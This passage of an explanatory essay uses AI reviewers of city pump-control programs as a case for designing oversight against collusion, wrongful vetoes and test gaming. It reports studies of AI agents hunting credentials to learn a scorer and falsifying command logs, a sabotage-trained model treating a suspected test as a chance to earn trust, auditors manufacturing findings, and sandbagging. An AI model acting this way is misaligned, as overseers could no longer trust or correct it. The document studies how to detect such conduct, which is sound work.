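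A reward for proven flaws is harder to design. To keep the two companies from planting flaws and splitting the money, the city can fine the designer's company at least as much as it pays the reviewer. But the designer's company will then pay more for silence, since a deal also saves it the fine. If the fine equals the reward, the condition for a deal becomes

(1 − k)(G + R) > L + R

In the original example, the reward must now be at least 60 instead of 30. If the companies wasted only 20% of any payment, the reward would have to be at least 300. If they wasted nothing, no reward would be large enough, because the fine and the reward would cancel out between them. The city therefore needs to make hidden payments difficult as well as offer a reward.

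The reviewer may also fear retaliation. Banerjee has proposed a rule for programs that set prices. It guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others then try to punish it. In theory, the guarantee alone breaks up collusion among the sellers, and nobody ever has to pay it. The city could similarly promise to cover a reviewer's losses if the other company later blocks the reviewer's sound programs in revenge. This would remove the fear of revenge, but by refusing a deal the reviewer would still give up the profit from having its own flawed programs approved.

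Immunity also works only if there is an agreement to confess, and two AIs that have merely learned to be lenient with each other may not have one. The city would do better to reward AIs for demonstrating flaws than for confessing.

### Rotation

Tirole argues that long relationships make it easier to trade favors, so an organization may want to keep them short. His examples are outside consultants, civil servants who move between posts, and anonymous referees at academic journals. Laffont and Tirole add that frequent rotation makes it harder for officials and firms to build trust.

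In the tacit deal, a company with δ = 0.9 would need a reward of 368 to report a flaw. If the city has several possible reviewers, the same two companies might have only a 20% chance of meeting again the next year with their roles reversed. If they otherwise never do business again, δ falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This is below the limit of 0.2, so the deal fails even without a reward for reporting.

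Rotation works less well in a small industry. If only four companies make pump controls, they will keep reviewing one another's programs, and each may go easy on the others to protect its reputation with all of them. A new reviewer also needs time to learn how the old pipes behave. Tirole notes the same drawback with consultants, who often have limited access to information.

For AI reviewers, Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions and partners. But a new version of the same model may have learned the same leniency, so the city should rotate companies as well as versions.

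### Separation

The city can also make approval more expensive to buy by dividing it among several reviewers. Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting tasks and information among regulators can protect against capture by industry, because each regulator has less freedom to do favors.

Suppose three reviewers would each lose 20 from the flawed program and earn no reward for reporting it. Half of any payment is wasted, so the designer's company must spend 40 to buy each reviewer's approval. If each reviewer has a veto, the company must buy all three approvals for 120, which is more than the 100 it stands to gain. If two reviewers must agree on a veto, the company needs to buy only two approvals for 80, so the deal is profitable.

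This protection disappears when the reviewers guard against different harms. If the program harms only the poor district, the competitor and the insurer will approve it anyway, so the designer's company needs to buy off only the tenants' association. The city would need at least two reviewers who lose from each kind of harm, and three in this example.

Separating roles matters inside an organization too. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains an AI for performance should not also decide what counts as evidence of collusion. In the city's case, the office that negotiates the pump contract shouldn't also investigate the reviewers.

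### Restricted communication

A deal is harder to enforce if the parties can't see whether the others have kept it. Auctioneers use sealed bids partly because a cartel member can then undercut the others without their noticing at once. Authorities may also stop companies from signaling their plans in public. The European Commission, for example, made container shipping companies stop announcing price intentions that didn't bind them.

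The city could collect sealed objections from several reviewers and tell the designer's company what the flaw is but not who found it. A company that had bribed all the reviewers wouldn't know which one had broken the deal. This doesn't work with only one reviewer, because the company would know who vetoed the design.

Secrecy has disadvantages. The designer's company may need to question the reviewer about a flaw, and outsiders will find it harder to check whether the reviewers are doing their job. Secrecy also doesn't stop tacit deals, which require no messages, only memory and a way to see the outcome. The city could remove the AI's memory by starting each review with a fresh copy of the reviewing AI, with no record of earlier reviews, but the people who run the company will still remember how its last program fared.

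Drexler also suggests denying AIs a shared clock and rerunning them from a saved state to see what they would do under different conditions. Ordinary text filters are not enough, since language models can already pass each other messages that human overseers fail to notice.

### Different training origins

If the designer and the reviewer use copies of the same model, each may be able to predict what the other will let through. Drexler recommends treating several copies as a single source of information for some purposes. A city that follows this advice would count three reviewers using the same model as one when calculating how hard they would be to corrupt.

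Keppo and colleagues' results and the studies of unintended shared errors also support using different models. The city could require each company to disclose which model it uses, who trained it and how the company has modified it. The model's name alone isn't enough, because a developer can change a model slightly and present it as new. For the same reason, any penalty should apply to the company and not to a particular version of its AI.

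Different origins make it harder for two AIs to coordinate through similar reasoning, but both can still gain from a deal. The two AIs in Yudkowsky's table would both prefer the coin toss to a shutdown even if their training were entirely different.

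## Limiting vetoes that block sound designs

Rewards for finding flaws encourage the reviewer to object, and some of its objections will be wrong. Wrongful vetoes have three main causes. The reviewer may see a flaw that isn't there. It may be unable to judge the program and distrust the designer's reasons for choosing it. Or it may know the program is sound and block it to gain something for itself. The city needs to know which of these caused a veto, because a rule that stops opportunistic vetoes can also keep an honest reviewer from objecting.

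### Honest error

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six AI models from six companies review 1,036 short programs, some correct and some buggy. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs either way.

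The study repeats an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which found much higher rates. Farrag checked the benchmark and found many errors. For one of its three collections of programs, the published code defined tests but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed. Eight faulty programs were labeled "correct" and counted 46 times because they were repeated.

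| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| New models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| New models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| New models, labels corrected again | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, reflects newer models and other changes in the setup, not the audit, because both figures use the original labels. The last row gives the rates after a further search found real defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Farrag looked mainly at programs the reviewers had rejected, so the final rates may be slightly too low. A city that counts its reviewer's wrongful vetoes could make the same mistake as the benchmark and count some correct vetoes as wrongful.

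Even a 5.9% rate of rejecting correct programs matters when most programs are correct. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about 35% of the rejected programs are correct.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar pattern in chip design. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of circuit descriptions, each with one correct version and one buggy version. Depending on the model, they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct versions, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Shen and colleagues found the opposite in patches to Django, where reviewers missed about half the flaws and rejected few correct patches. The size of the task may explain the difference. A pump program is more like a large codebase than a short exercise, so the city shouldn't expect miss rates as low as those in the chip study.

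Honest errors appear in the record of decisions as specific objections that turn out to be false. Mahmud's reviewers misapplied rules of the programming language and invented requirements about timing or style. Jin and Chen add that models may predict crashes without evidence. Such errors should be about as common whether or not the reviewer has something to gain from a veto.

Asking the same AI again helps little. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each circuit, and all five agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. In Farrag's study, 28 of 167 wrongful rejections became approvals on a second try. Asking for the reasons before the verdict worked better in Mahmud's tests, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Farrag, like Jin and Chen, asked for the verdict first, which may be one reason that explanations didn't help in those studies.

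### Rational distrust

A reviewer can have good reason to refuse most proposals even when most are good. Ali and colleagues show how in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, with an example we can apply to the pumps.

Suppose the designer has found eight workable programs, and whatever benefits the reviewer also benefits the residents. Compared with the old controller, each program is worth x to the designer and 2 − x to the reviewer, where x is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so large values are rare. A program is good for everyone if x is below 2, which is true of 86% of programs.

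The designer sees all eight programs and proposes one. The reviewer has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate it, and the designer doesn't know whether it can. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If the reviewer could never evaluate a proposal, the designer would propose its own favorite. The highest of eight values averages 2.72, so the reviewer would lose 0.72 on average and would refuse.
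2. If the reviewer could always evaluate the proposal, it would approve anything with x below 2. The designer would propose its favorite among those.
3. With a one-in-four chance, the reviewer can't simply approve whatever it is unable to evaluate. The designer would then gamble on its favorite whenever that was worth at least a third more than its best mutually beneficial program. The reviewer would lose on average.
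4. The reviewer can't always refuse such proposals either. The designer would then stop gambling, and the reviewer would do better to approve.
5. In equilibrium, the reviewer approves about 17% of the proposals it can't evaluate. The designer gambles only if its favorite is worth nearly three times as much as the safer choice.

The designer therefore offers a mutually beneficial program 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals pass. The reviewer approves 21% of all proposals after evaluating them and another 13% blindly. About four in five of its vetoes block a program that would have benefited both sides. Yet the reviewer isn't making a mistake, because its vetoes discourage the designer from gambling more often.

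Both sides would gain if a lottery chose among the eight programs. The reviewer would no longer have to worry about why the designer had picked a particular program. It would approve any program it couldn't evaluate, because the average program benefits it. The gains in the table are from Ali and colleagues, and the last column follows from their model.

| How the proposal is chosen | Designer's gain | Reviewer's gain | Chance of installing a harmful program |
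|---|---|---|---|
| Designer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Lottery among all eight | 0.90 | 1.03 | 10% |
| Designer is bound to choose a mutually beneficial one | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0% |

The lottery lets harmful programs through five times as often. Both sides still gain because the harm in this example is usually mild. If one program in eight could burst a main, the programs might be harmful on average, and the reviewer would be right to refuse the lottery too. The eight programs must also be a fair sample, because a designer that writes the list could fill it with programs it likes.

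Giving the designer more options can lead to more vetoes of sound designs. With three programs to choose from, the designer's favorite has an average x of 1.83, so even a reviewer that can't evaluate anything will approve it. With four, the average is 2.08, and that reviewer will no longer approve. As the number of programs grows, nearly every proposal is mutually beneficial, but the approval rate falls toward 25%.

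Ali and colleagues find a similar effect when the designer searches for programs one at a time. In one example, doubling the speed at which the designer finds programs lowers its payoff by 44% and the reviewer's by 35%. The faster designer can pass over modest programs and wait for one that suits it better. The reviewer expects this and starts refusing programs. A reviewer could have the same suspicion about an AI that can write thousands of pump programs overnight.

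Vetoes made out of distrust leave a different record from honest errors. The distrustful reviewer names no particular flaw and mostly vetoes programs it couldn't evaluate. In the example, it approves 84% of the proposals it can evaluate and 17% of the others.

### Blocking for advantage

In a *hold-up*, the reviewer blocks a sound program, or threatens to, so that the designer will pay it to stop. The payment depends on how much delay harms each side. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that a bargaining game needs a disagreement point, the result if either side refuses to cooperate. In a hold-up, that result is the delay.

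Suppose a competitor vetoes a design over an objection it doesn't believe, and this starts a ten-week dispute. Each week costs the designer's company 4 and earns the competitor 2, because the competitor services the old controller while it stays in use. If they don't settle, the designer's company loses 40 and the competitor gains 20. Both do better if the designer's company pays the competitor between 20 and 40 to drop the objection. If they settle on the midpoint, the competitor gets 30.

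| Competitor's gain or loss per week of delay | Payment if they split the difference |
|---|---|
| +2 | 30 |
| 0 | 20 |
| −2 | 10 |
| −4 | 0 |

If delay costs the competitor money, the designer's company may also refuse its demand, since the competitor would lose by carrying out the threat. Shortening the dispute also weakens the threat. A four-week limit cuts the payment in the first row from 30 to 12, but it may be too short to confirm a subtle flaw.

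The residents can lose even if the program is never delayed. For example, the designer's company might settle by agreeing to use the competitor's overpriced valves and pass the expense on to the city.

US defense contractors that keep their work during a protest, sometimes through a temporary contract, have a similar opportunity, Washington Technology notes. But there is little evidence of widespread abuse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2025) told Congress that companies had protested at most 1.5% of Defense Department procurements over five years. Protesters won some form of relief in 52% of cases in fiscal year 2025, according to Pillsbury's *Government Accountability Office Publishes Fiscal Year 2025 Bid Protest Statistics*.

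The other protests weren't necessarily abusive. *Bid Protests* (Patton, 2025) explains that a protest without merit is frivolous only if the company filed it in bad faith. For the same reason, the city can't measure hold-up by counting failed objections.

Another way to limit such vetoes is to check whether they follow the reviewer's own interests. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test of this kind for people who rank one another's work. The test checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain, and it relies on the work being assigned to reviewers at random.

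Several cities could assign programs to companies at random and pool their records. Suppose companies that stood to lose sales vetoed 12 of 40 programs, while companies with nothing at stake vetoed 4 of 40. If the companies' interests made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise about 2.4% of the time. The gap wouldn't prove bad faith, because a company that sells a similar product may also be better at finding a program's flaws. It also wouldn't show which of the 12 vetoes were dishonest.

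### A limited number of vetoes

Suppose a group of cities submits 20 programs a year to one reviewer and allows it two vetoes. The reviewer will probably save its vetoes for its strongest suspicions, so the limit reduces vetoes based on weak evidence. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) gives some theoretical support for such limits. It studies decisions based on an interested party's information, and the best rule it identifies fixes a quota for each decision in advance.

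Limiting vetoes does less to prevent hold-up than it seems to, because if the designer's company gives in to a threat, the reviewer hasn't used a veto and can threaten the next company. The limit also makes distrust more dangerous. A reviewer with no vetoes left must approve programs it can't evaluate, so the designer can propose whatever it likes.

If each of the 20 programs has a 5% chance of being flawed, there is a 7.5% chance that at least three are flawed, and the reviewer can block only two. A hostile designer could also use up the vetoes by submitting two obviously bad programs first. The cities can prevent this by counting only the vetoes they later reject toward the limit.

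### A charge for vetoes that fail

A charge discourages weak objections, but it can easily be too high. Suppose the competitor loses 20 if a flawed program goes into service, and the city upholds three quarters of objections to real flaws. If the city rejects an objection, the program goes ahead and the competitor pays F. When the competitor thinks the chance of a flaw is p, it objects only if

0.75p × 20 > (1 − 0.75p) × F

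Suppose the competitor is 60% sure of a flaw, and its objection has a 45% chance of success. If the charge for a failed objection is 5, the competitor expects to save 9 and pay 2.75, so it objects. Raising the charge to 20 increases the expected payment to 11, so the competitor keeps quiet. If the flaw would cost the residents 400, the objection would have saved them 180 on average. A charge of 80 would deter the competitor from objecting even if it were certain of the flaw.

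The city might reasonably choose a charge of 20, because ten weeks of delay earn the competitor 20 in the hold-up example, and a smaller charge would leave a dishonest veto profitable. Removing the profit from delay would be safer, for instance by having another company service the old controller during a dispute. A small charge would then be enough.

Requiring equal deposits from both sides also helps limit vetoes of sound designs. Some blockchain systems accept a result unless someone challenges it, and *Hollow Victory* (2025) describes a design in which both sides post a deposit when a dispute begins. If the winner of the pump dispute received the loser's deposit, the rival would lose its deposit if its veto was overturned.

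| Charge or deposit | Certainty needed to object, charge only | Certainty needed to object, equal deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 22% |
| 20 | 67% | 44% |
| 80 | Never objects | 59% |

With deposits of 20, the competitor that is 60% sure would object. But deposits also increase what the designer's company would pay for silence, and they work less well when several reviewers compete for one reward. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) finds that, under realistic conditions, designs with a single winner can both protect honest challengers from loss and deter dishonest proposers only within tight limits, if at all.

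Charging the reviewer for vetoes does little to prevent confident mistakes, since a reviewer that is sure of an imaginary flaw will still object. It discourages vetoes made out of distrust, but this gives the designer more freedom to gamble.

Bartolanzo and Dolman, in *The 5 Percent Squeeze*, argue that even the US penalty for baseless protests, at most 5% of payments, could discourage legitimate protests. The penalty may also be too weak to stop abusive ones. GAO quotes an industry estimate that contractors expect profit margins of 7% to 13%, so a company that forfeits 5% of its payments could still profit from the delay.

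GAO also warned that if it received the charges, it might seem to have a reason to dismiss protests. To avoid the same conflict of interest, the city should not keep the money.

### A duty to show the flaw

Requiring reviewers to demonstrate flaws guards against pretexts and many honest errors, but the rule must specify which program they have to run. In Farrag's study, a coding agent reviewed 300 programs and was allowed to run them. In 168 reviews, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so it never tested the flaw it had reported.

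Jin and Chen proposed an automatic check that compares the original program with the reviewer's fix and dismisses the objection if both give the same results, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's tests on Python programs, the check reduced wrongful rejections from 12.5% to 8.6% but increased missed bugs from 0.8% to 1.2%. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, that is roughly one more missed bug for every 90 wrongful rejections avoided. The city might accept this trade-off for faults that waste electricity but not for faults that could burst a main.

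Requiring the reviewer to show a flaw before vetoing is most dangerous when the veto comes from distrust. A reviewer that can't evaluate a program has no flaw to show, so it must approve. The reviewer is in this position in step 3 of the cherry-picking example, where the designer gambles so often that the reviewer loses on average. It may therefore be worth keeping the unexplained veto for programs the reviewer had no real chance to study.

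### A menu of designs

The city could require the designer to offer several programs and let the reviewer choose one or refuse them all, which makes it harder for the designer to offer only its favorite. In the example from Ali and colleagues, a reviewer that can't evaluate any program will approve a single proposal only if the designer had at most three programs to choose from, but will pick at random between two proposals if the designer had up to six.

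A menu that is too short can lower the approval rate. With eight workable programs and a one-in-four chance of evaluation, a menu of two lowers it from 34% to about 25%. The designer can include one acceptable program for a reviewer that can tell the difference and one harmful program for a reviewer that can't. When there are very many programs, the menu must include at least 37% of them to get blind approval.

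With eight programs, a menu of three is long enough, because the designer's three favorites have an average x of 1.88. But a reviewer that chose among them at random would pick a harmful one slightly more than a third of the time.

The designer could also offer three nearly identical programs, so the city would have to define how much they must differ. A menu does little to prevent honest errors, since a reviewer that misreads one program may misread them all. It also doesn't prevent hold-up, because the reviewer can still reject every program.

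### Better-informed reviewers

Training, better simulators and more time to study the program all make the reviewer more likely to understand it. In the cherry-picking example, raising the chance of evaluation from one in four to one in two doubles both sides' expected gains and the approval rate, which rises to about 68%.

The designer still offers a harmful program 16% of the time, because the reviewer becomes more willing to approve programs it can't evaluate. The chance of installing a harmful program therefore rises from 2% to 4%. The reviewer approves all the programs it can't evaluate only once it can evaluate about two thirds of proposals. Beyond that point, increasing the reviewer's knowledge makes the designer offer harmful programs less often.

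Knowledge should also reduce honest errors, but it doesn't remove the motive for hold-up. Access to the designer's plans may even show the competitor when delay would hurt most. Explanations may reduce objections. Bid protests against US Defense Department contracts fell by 48% over ten years, and GAO lists fuller explanations to losing bidders as one possible reason.

### Appeal to the principal

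The city could let the designer appeal a veto, and the city would install the program if the appeal succeeds. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of flawed programs and blocks 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that an appeal panel overturns 80% of the wrongful vetoes and 20% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 programs if 50 are flawed.

| | Without appeal | With appeal |
|---|---|---|
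| Sound programs blocked | 95 | 19 |
| Flawed programs installed | 10 | 18 |

Appeals prevent 76 wrongful vetoes but let through eight more flawed programs. Appeals are worthwhile only if letting through a flawed program does less than 9.5 times as much harm as a wrongful veto.

An appeal works best when the reviewer's objection is an honest error or a pretext, and the panel can check it by rerunning a demonstration. It works badly against distrust, because the panel probably understands the program even less well than the reviewer does. A slow appeal also helps a reviewer that benefits from delay. The US Government Accountability Office must decide nearly all protests over federal contracts within 100 days, and an agency can let the new contract go ahead sooner if it explains in writing why the need is urgent.

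The city could adopt both rules, but the designer's company would then have a reason to make every program seem urgent.

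## Testing the protocol before relying on it

The city needs to know how often its reviewer makes mistakes before it can set sensible rewards and charges or decide how many reviewers to hire. It can find out by testing the reviewer on programs whose quality the city already knows.

### How to run the test

1. An independent team takes working pump programs and adds a harmful flaw to each. It runs every altered program in the simulator to confirm that the harm occurs.
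2. The team adds programs that it has good reason to think are sound, such as ones that have run other cities' pumps for years.
3. It removes clues such as file dates, numbers the programs at random, and stores the list of flawed ones where neither company's AI can reach it.
4. The reviewer examines all the programs with the same deadline, access and pay as in a real review.
5. The city counts the flawed programs that the reviewer passed and the sound ones that it blocked.

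The city must also check every approved program against the list before installing it, so that a planted flaw never reaches the pumps.

An AI may work hard to find such a list. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gans and Holden (2026) report in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that the agents searched for exposed credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked. Some also found ways to make a record of their commands show actions they hadn't taken. The city should therefore keep its record of the review on a machine that the reviewer can't alter.

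The sound programs are as important as the flawed ones, because without them a reviewer that objects to everything would get a perfect score. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers to look for a hidden quirk. When the model had no quirk but was instructed not to deny having goals, the auditor reached the correct conclusion in only 8% of trials. It usually reported, wrongly, that the model had a goal of maximizing user engagement.

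Rewarding auditors for what they report can make this worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded AI auditors for alarming findings or for identifying planted behavior. The auditors learned to manufacture findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers had to change the reward and include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare.

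As Farrag's audit showed, programs labeled sound may not be, so the city should check each apparent wrongful veto before counting it.

The share of flawed programs also affects the result. If half the test programs are flawed, the reviewer may expect flaws and search harder than usual. But at a realistic share of 2%, the city would need 15,000 test programs to include 300 flawed ones. A reasonable compromise is to mix the test programs with real ones over many months without telling the reviewer how many are tests.

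### What a clean result supports

Suppose the reviewer catches all 300 planted flaws. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would catch all 300 only 4.9% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. The city can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. When a reviewer catches every planted flaw, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of flaws, though this is a little too high for small samples.

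| Planted flaws, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

These figures treat each flaw as a separate trial. If the team made 30 variations on each of ten flaws, a reviewer that recognized one variation would probably recognize the other 29. The test would then be closer to ten trials than to 300, and the limit for ten trials is 26%. The limit is also higher for any single kind of harm. If only 20 of the 300 flaws reduced pressure in the poor district, the limit for that kind of flaw is 14%.

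Wrongful vetoes are usually common enough to estimate from a smaller sample. If the reviewer blocks 20 of 100 sound programs, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%.

### Flaws that a capable designer would choose

The 1% limit applies only to flaws like the planted ones. The team can plant only flaws it can think of and confirm. A hostile designer can try thousands of flaws and keep the one the reviewer is least likely to notice. That flaw may be much harder to find than the average planted flaw, and a larger sample of planted flaws wouldn't correct for this.

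The city can narrow the gap by making the planting team more like a hostile designer. It could give the team a strong AI, let it practice against a copy of the reviewer's AI, and pay it for each flaw the reviewer misses. But some of the gap will remain if the designer's AI is much more capable than the team's.

The reviewer may also recognize the test and behave differently. An honest reviewer might take more care. A reviewer with a side deal would have reason to catch every planted flaw and pass only its partner's flaws. Suppose it catches every flaw in the 80% of flawed test programs that it recognizes, but misses 60% of the flaws in programs it takes for real. The test will show a miss rate of 12%, while the rate for real programs is 60%.

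Some AI models consider whether they are in a test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude to sabotage its developer, Anthropic. In one simulated exchange, an employee pressed it to release another model without permission. It refused, after noting in its written reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later.

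Real materials make a test harder to recognize. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code from real use. Its tests then scored 32.8% on a measure of realism, up from 4.6%. The change had no significant effect on how often the tested models cheated, so recognition may not have mattered much there. For the pumps, the team could use recent programs and actual sensor recordings.

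### Searches for a deliberately hidden goal

AI researchers have run similar tests on AI models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four human teams to investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers during training. One supposed bias favored answers that recommended movies. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and conceal doing so.

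*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The result is encouraging, but the teams examined only one model and had no sound models to compare it with, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would raise a false alarm.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to attempt it many times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity, so a reviewer that does well with this access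 might do much worse without it. The researchers had also used the same exercise while developing the agent, which may have inflated its success rate.

Later exercises included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also retrain them.

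| | Sandbagging models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With retraining | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The investigators judged only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If they had approved all five without testing them, they would have been right about three. After the first phase, they were confident that only one of the five was fit for use, but that model was sandbagging. Retraining helped them because a single worked example could restore a sandbagging model's full ability, but retraining sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to estimate error rates.

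In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues reported a much better result. Their human auditor had two hours to classify three saboteurs and two harmless models, using about 2,100 test conversations that an AI had already run, and got all five right. The AI's summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The AI had noticed clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages hid this evidence. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A city should likewise ask its reviewer for the worst individual failures as well as an overall rating.

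The two exercises differed in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, while Taylor's first team had set out to fool the second. A city that plants obvious flaws may get a result like the first auditor's and then face a designer more like Taylor's first team.

AuditBench shows how much the method of planting a hidden behavior matters. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool.

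The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Most of the extra tools made the agent less successful on the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built with only one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. For the same reason, the city should have more than one team plant flaws, using different methods.

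### When the veto is worth having

Once the city has both error rates, it can compare the veto with its other choices. Suppose 2% of designs are harmful and cost the residents 1,000 each, while each sound design is worth 10, compared with keeping the old controller. If the city installs everything, the average value per design is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2

If it installs nothing, the value is 0. With a reviewer that misses 10% of harmful designs and blocks 20% of sound ones, it is

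0.98 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 7.84 − 2 = 5.84

In general, if a share h of designs is harmful, the reviewer misses a share m of those and blocks a share q of sound designs, and a sound design gains g while a harmful one costs c, the value is

(1 − h)(1 − q)g − hmc

In the example, this is 7.84 − 20m. It reaches zero when m is 0.392, so the city would do better to keep the old controller if the reviewer missed more than 39.2% of harmful designs. If the review costs money, this limit is lower. Even at a 10% miss rate, a review that costs more than 5.84 per design isn't worth having.

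A reviewer that recognizes tests can mislead the city about which side of the limit it is on. The reviewer that missed 12% of flaws in the test and 60% in operation would appear to be worth 5.44 per design but would actually lose 4.16.

The city won't know exactly how many designs are harmful, but a rough estimate is often enough. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the veto is the best of the three choices if between about 0.2% and 7.4% of designs are harmful. The city would do better to install everything if the share is lower, and nothing if it is higher. The share can rise over time, because a designer that discovers what the reviewer misses has reason to submit harmful designs more often.

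The formula also helps the city decide how strict a reviewer should be. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had AI models look for misbehavior in the records of other AIs' work. With false alarms held to 5%, the best models caught nearly all cheating on how tasks were scored and about 80% of sandbagging. Catching more would have meant more false alarms. A pump reviewer that missed 20% of harmful designs and blocked 5% of sound ones would be worth 5.31, slightly less than the stricter reviewer's 5.84. If a harmful design cost only 500, the order would reverse, with 7.31 for the lenient reviewer and 6.84 for the strict one. (Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried refused to review the records at all, which is another reason for a trial run.)

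The harm at stake also determines how many flaws the city has to plant. If a harmful design would do 1,000 in harm, the miss rate has to be below 39.2%, and the city can be 95% confident of that after seven planted flaws with no misses. With a harm of 100,000, the limit would be 0.39%, and the city would need 763 flaws with no misses. For the worst disasters, planted flaws alone can't provide enough evidence, and the city also needs physical protection, such as relief valves that work whatever the program does.

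### Signs to watch in operation

A reviewer that passes the test can get worse later, so the city should keep mixing test programs in with the real ones, and it must keep their timing secret. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates a company that misreports only when it knows no audit is due. The audits found no discrepancy in any of 12 rounds when the schedule was public, but keeping it private let them detect two simple kinds of cheating in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds. Gans and Holden similarly find that even rare audits can deter an AI if it can't learn in advance which of its actions will be audited and can't destroy the evidence. Their result also requires that the AI's developer can set large enough penalties in training.

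The table lists some patterns that should worry the city. Most have an innocent explanation too, so each needs a further check.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws pass only between one designer and one reviewer | A side deal, or code that the reviewer finds unfamiliar | Submit the same flaws under another company's name |
| Vetoes rise when the reviewer could gain sales | Hold-up, or better knowledge of similar products | Plant sound programs that threaten its sales and others that don't |
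| The reviewer catches planted flaws but misses ones that operators find later | It recognizes the tests, or the planted flaws are too easy | Plant new flaws modeled on the ones it missed |
| The veto rate changes suddenly | A new version of the reviewer's AI, or better programs | Repeat the original test |

Suppose a reviewer misses 5 of 50 planted flaws in other companies' programs but 5 of 10 in one company's. If it treated all the programs alike, it would miss at least five of those ten only about 0.8% of the time. But if the city tracks 20 pairs of companies, at least one pair will look this bad by chance about 14% of the time. The pattern therefore justifies resubmitting the same flaws under another name, but not accusing anyone of a deal. The second test should show whether the reviewer treats that company differently, unless the code's style reveals who wrote it.

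### When to suspend the arrangement

Some events should lead to suspension at once, before anyone knows the full explanation:

- The list of planted flaws has leaked.
- The two companies have hidden a payment or another business tie.
- The reviewing company has changed its AI without telling the city.
- An approved program has caused serious harm through a flaw of a kind that the reviewer had caught in tests.

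To catch gradual decline, the city needs to set a numerical limit in advance. In the example, the reviewer missed 10% of flaws when the city hired it, and the veto stops being worthwhile if the miss rate reaches 39.2%. The city could plant 30 flaws in each period and suspend the arrangement if the reviewer misses eight or more. A reviewer that still missed 10% would fail this test 0.8% of the time, while one that had declined to 39.2% would fail it 95% of the time.

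More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With monthly batches of 30, the unchanged reviewer would have a 9% chance of failing at least once in a year. If each check had a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance would be 46%. The city can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. In the simulated audits, such a correction kept the overall false-alarm rate at or below 6.5%, but it delayed detection of one kind of cheating.

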